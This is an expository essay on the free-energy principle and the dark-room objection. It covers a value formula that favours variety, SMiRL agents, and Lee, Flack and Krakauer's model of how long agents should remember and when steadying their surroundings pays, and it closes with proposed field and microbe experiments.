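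A defender of the theory could say that people also predict that they will see friends and go for walks. But Sun and Firestone object that a prediction is optimistic only if it matches what someone wants. The theory was supposed to replace desires with predictions, and this reply seems to reintroduce desires and call them predictions.

Pessimistic predictions also pose a problem. Someone who expects to drink too much tonight may bring less cash or ask friends to keep an eye on them. If people act to fulfil their predictions, this person should drink more instead. Sun and Firestone also point out that Seth and colleagues never say how long the long term is. A terminally ill patient who takes a trip they have always wanted has little time left to benefit from better predictions.

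### Whether the added expectations save the theory

If animals expect food and warmth, the theory no longer predicts that they will stay in a dark room, but it also no longer implies that they want simple surroundings. An animal will try to bring about whatever it expects, whether that is a constant temperature or a varied diet. *A variational approach to niche construction* in effect takes this view, since it predicts that organisms will change their surroundings according to their expectations. Saying that honeybees expect a nest temperature of 35°C tells us no more than saying that 35°C is the nest's set point.

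*Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* makes explicit the role of assumptions about an agent's preferences. An agent that minimises free energy brings its beliefs into line with the world, but it seeks particular states only if it has preferences for them. Most of what the theory predicts about the agent's surroundings therefore depends on those preferences.

Learning is a better addition because the reward for information follows from the mathematics, so researchers don't have to choose it separately for each case. As with curiosity, exploration should stop once there is nothing left to learn. But if nobody specifies the time period, a defender can explain continued exploration by saying that it will be useful later.

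Some versions of the theory do make distinctive predictions about variety. In Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues' *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013), the value of a plan is

value = entropy of outcomes + average of log₂ P(outcome | goals)

where the last term is high when the plan leads to outcomes that the agent expects, or in other words wants. (They use natural logarithms, but bits are easier to compare here.) Suppose someone likes two chocolate bars equally, so that each has a probability of one half. Always buying the same bar has a value of 0 − 1 = −1, while choosing each half the time has a value of 1 − 1 = 0. The person should therefore vary what they buy. If they are choosing between two cars and give one of them a probability of 99%, always choosing that car has a value of about −0.01. An even mixture has a value of about −2.3.

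Under this formula, the animal should also leave the permanently lit room, because it should now prefer a mixture of 90% light and 10% darkness. Someone who only maximised reward would have no reason to vary between two equally good bars, so an experiment could tell the two accounts apart. It would have to measure people's preferences first, in a separate task, and rule out simpler reasons for variety, such as getting tired of one flavour. Because the formula favours variety among equally good outcomes, it does not imply that agents should simplify their lives.

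Recent work still relies on expectations that researchers have to supply. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) describes replacing reward functions with prior probabilities for desired outcomes as standard practice. Lundh thinks the dark room objection fails because surprise is always relative to a particular model, and humans prefer light. But Lundh doubts that preferences are a kind of belief, and finds it hard to see how a bacterium could have optimistic beliefs about the future.

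In 2019, Glen Berseth and colleagues tested artificial agents without such built-in preferences. Their program, SMiRL, rewarded agents only for reaching states similar to those they had already experienced. In unstable settings, the agents learned useful behaviour. In Tetris, for example, they cleared rows because this kept the board looking familiar as new shapes fell. Seeking familiar states can therefore produce order in surroundings that would otherwise become disordered. In a static setting, however, an agent of this kind can earn its reward by doing almost nothing, so the dark room is a real possibility there.

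### How long to remember in a changing world

Lee, Flack and Krakauer (2024), in *Constructing stability*, approach the question through the resources that learning takes. In their model, an agent has to guess which of two states is more likely, such as food being on the left or on the right. The more likely side sometimes switches, and with the settings they mostly use, it has the food about 60% of the time.

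The chance of a switch at each step is 1/τ_E, so one side stays better for τ_E steps on average. Complexity Science Hub's *Why Elephants Never Forget* (2024) compares the two states to wet and dry seasons. Unlike real seasons, which follow a calendar, the switches in the model come at random, so the agent can't learn a timetable.

The agent takes a noisy reading at each step and combines it with its previous estimate:

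new estimate = (1 − β) × latest reading + β × previous estimate

The agent has no memory if β is 0 and never learns if β is 1. In between, its memory lasts τ_m = −1/ln β steps, the time it takes for the weight of an old reading to fall to about 37% of its original value. This is about 9.5 steps when β is 0.9 and about 19.5 when β is 0.95.

Lee and colleagues measure the cost of a poor estimate by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the extra surprise, in bits, from using the wrong probabilities. If food is on the left 60% of the time and the agent believes the chance is 50%, the cost is

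0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.03 bits

per step. If the agent still believes the chance is 40%, because the sides have switched and its memory is out of date, the cost is about 0.12 bits. An outdated belief is therefore about four times as costly as having no opinion.

A long memory helps by averaging out the noise in the readings, but it also keeps the agent wrong for longer after each switch. When switches are rare, the part of the cost that depends on memory is roughly

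C × τ_m² / τ_E − G × ln τ_m

where C and G are constants. The first term is the cost of being out of date. It contains the square of τ_m because a longer memory makes the poor period both longer and, in their approximation, more costly per step. The other term is the benefit of averaging, which grows more and more slowly. The cost is lowest when an increase in memory adds as much to one as to the other:

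2C × τ_m / τ_E = G / τ_m

so the best τ_m is proportional to the square root of τ_E. If the surroundings change a quarter as often, the agent should remember for twice as long. For example, if the best memory is 10 steps when the better side switches every 100 steps on average, it is 20 steps when the switch comes every 400.

The agent's remaining error also halves, so slower surroundings are easier to predict, and the agent needs less memory relative to how long each state lasts. Lee and colleagues find that the rule also holds with more than two states and doesn't depend on this exact way of updating the estimate. But it applies only when the surroundings change slowly compared with the agent's memory.

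### When steadying the surroundings pays

Lee and colleagues then let agents change how often the better side switches. An agent has the most effect when its estimate is close to the truth. Suppose the natural chance of a switch is 20% per step. At the steadying strength they use as an illustration, an agent whose estimate is exactly right lowers the chance to 1%. One that destabilises its surroundings equally strongly raises it to 39%.

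This makes the surroundings steadier over time without making them simpler in other ways. There are still two states, and the better side is still better only 60% of the time. The model therefore supports the idea that agents benefit from slowing change, which is narrower than Sotala's idea. It also assumes that poor predictions harm the agent.

Even so, passive agents, which have no effect on their surroundings, can replace agents that steady them. If every agent in a population steadies the shared surroundings and has the best memory length for them, replacing a few with passive agents makes the better side switch slightly more often, so a slightly shorter memory becomes best. Passive agents with that shorter memory do better than the steadying agents and spread. Their spread makes switches even more frequent, and eventually no steadying agents are left.

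A few steadying agents can also invade a passive population, because they make their surroundings change more slowly and have the longer memory that suits slower change. When all agents share the same surroundings, some other type can invade almost any population, and there is generally no stable outcome.

But if steadying agents can keep the benefits to themselves, they take over, because each lives with the slower changes it has produced while its competitors don't. Agents that slow the changes more also replace those that slow them less. Lee and colleagues suggest that animals could keep such benefits private by hiding food or by using scents that others can't detect.

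Their abstract states that types that degrade the environment evolve when agents share the benefits. In the detailed results, these destabilising agents succeed only if they can force all their competitors to live in the same degraded surroundings, and they lose if they degrade only their own. Degrading the shared surroundings leaves the competitors with the wrong length of memory, while the destabilising agents have the right one.

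These comparisons are based only on how well each agent's estimates match its surroundings. *Outsourcing Memory Through Niche Construction* (Lee, Flack and Krakauer, 2022), an earlier version of the work, also included three other penalties, each with its own weight.

| Cost | How they measure it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor estimates | average divergence from the true probabilities | 0.03 bits for an agent with no opinion |
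| Complexity of memory | log₂(1 + 1/τ_m) | 0.14 bits for a memory of 10 steps, 0.07 for 20 |
| Steadying | divergence between the natural and altered switching rates | 0.62 bits for a fall from 20% to 1% |
| Precise senses | log₂ of the amount of sampling | 1 more bit each time the sampling doubles |

The complexity term falls as memory gets longer, because it represents how many different states an agent has to deal with in a short time. It doesn't include the energy needed to keep a larger brain alive.

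In these examples, whether steadying is worthwhile depends heavily on the weights. With the better side at 60%, an agent can limit its loss from poor estimates to 0.03 bits by always believing the chance is 50%, so steadying can't save more than that on estimates. If a bit of steadying counts as much as a bit of error, using 0.62 bits of steadying to save 0.03 bits of error isn't worthwhile unless it also greatly reduces the penalty for memory use. Otherwise, steadying must have a low weight or error a high one. The text and a figure caption contradict each other on whether a high weight on memory favours steadying agents, but both indicate that a high weight on steadying works against them.

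The condition about keeping the benefits helps in thinking about real animals. Complexity Science Hub gives the example of beavers, whose advantage from a pond may shrink if muskrats or fish use it too. But sharing a pond matters much less if the other animals don't compete with beavers for food or lodges. The pond also protects beavers from predators, a benefit the model leaves out. Lee and colleagues also apply their idea to macaques, suggesting that a stable ranking of power saves each animal from keeping track of every fight.

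### What field evidence could test the model

Lee and colleagues suggest starting with marine life, because saltiness and acidity stay the same for longer in some waters than in others. Researchers could record how long conditions last at many sites and test how long animals from each site keep relying on outdated information. For example, they could move food from one side of a tank to the other and count how many times each animal returns to the old side. If conditions last four times as long at one site as at another, animals from the steadier site should remember for about twice as long. The comparison should be within one species, since animals with less accurate senses also benefit from longer memories.

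In 2020, Leung and colleagues reported that algae populations kept in water with less predictable saltiness evolved to adjust less to their conditions. This supports the view that evolution responds to how long conditions last, but the study didn't test the square-root rule, and the algae weren't steadying their own surroundings.

A test of whether animals steady their surroundings would need to separate slower change from better conditions. A pond that lasts longer may also hold more food, and an animal could maintain it for the food alone. A field experiment could give territorial birds pairs of feeders. Each pair would always hold the same total amount of food, but one feeder would hold more than the other, and which one held more would switch at random. Pecking a button would delay the next switch. In some places the delay would benefit only the bird that pecked, while in others it would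 also benefit its neighbours. If birds respond to these benefits in the way the model predicts evolution will, they should peck more where they don't have to share.

The researchers could then put a light on the fuller feeder. A bird that had been pecking only to avoid wrong guesses should stop, because it would no longer need to remember anything. If it went on pecking, it would have some other reason, such as avoiding the effort of switching feeders.

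Such an experiment would test what individual birds choose, but the model is about which types evolve. Microbes would be better for testing evolution because they reproduce quickly. Researchers could mix a strain that keeps the acidity of its surroundings steady with one that doesn't, and grow them either in a shared flask or in separate droplets. To isolate the benefit of slower change, they would have to keep the average acidity the same in both. The model predicts that the steadying strain should last in the droplets but have no secure advantage in the flask.
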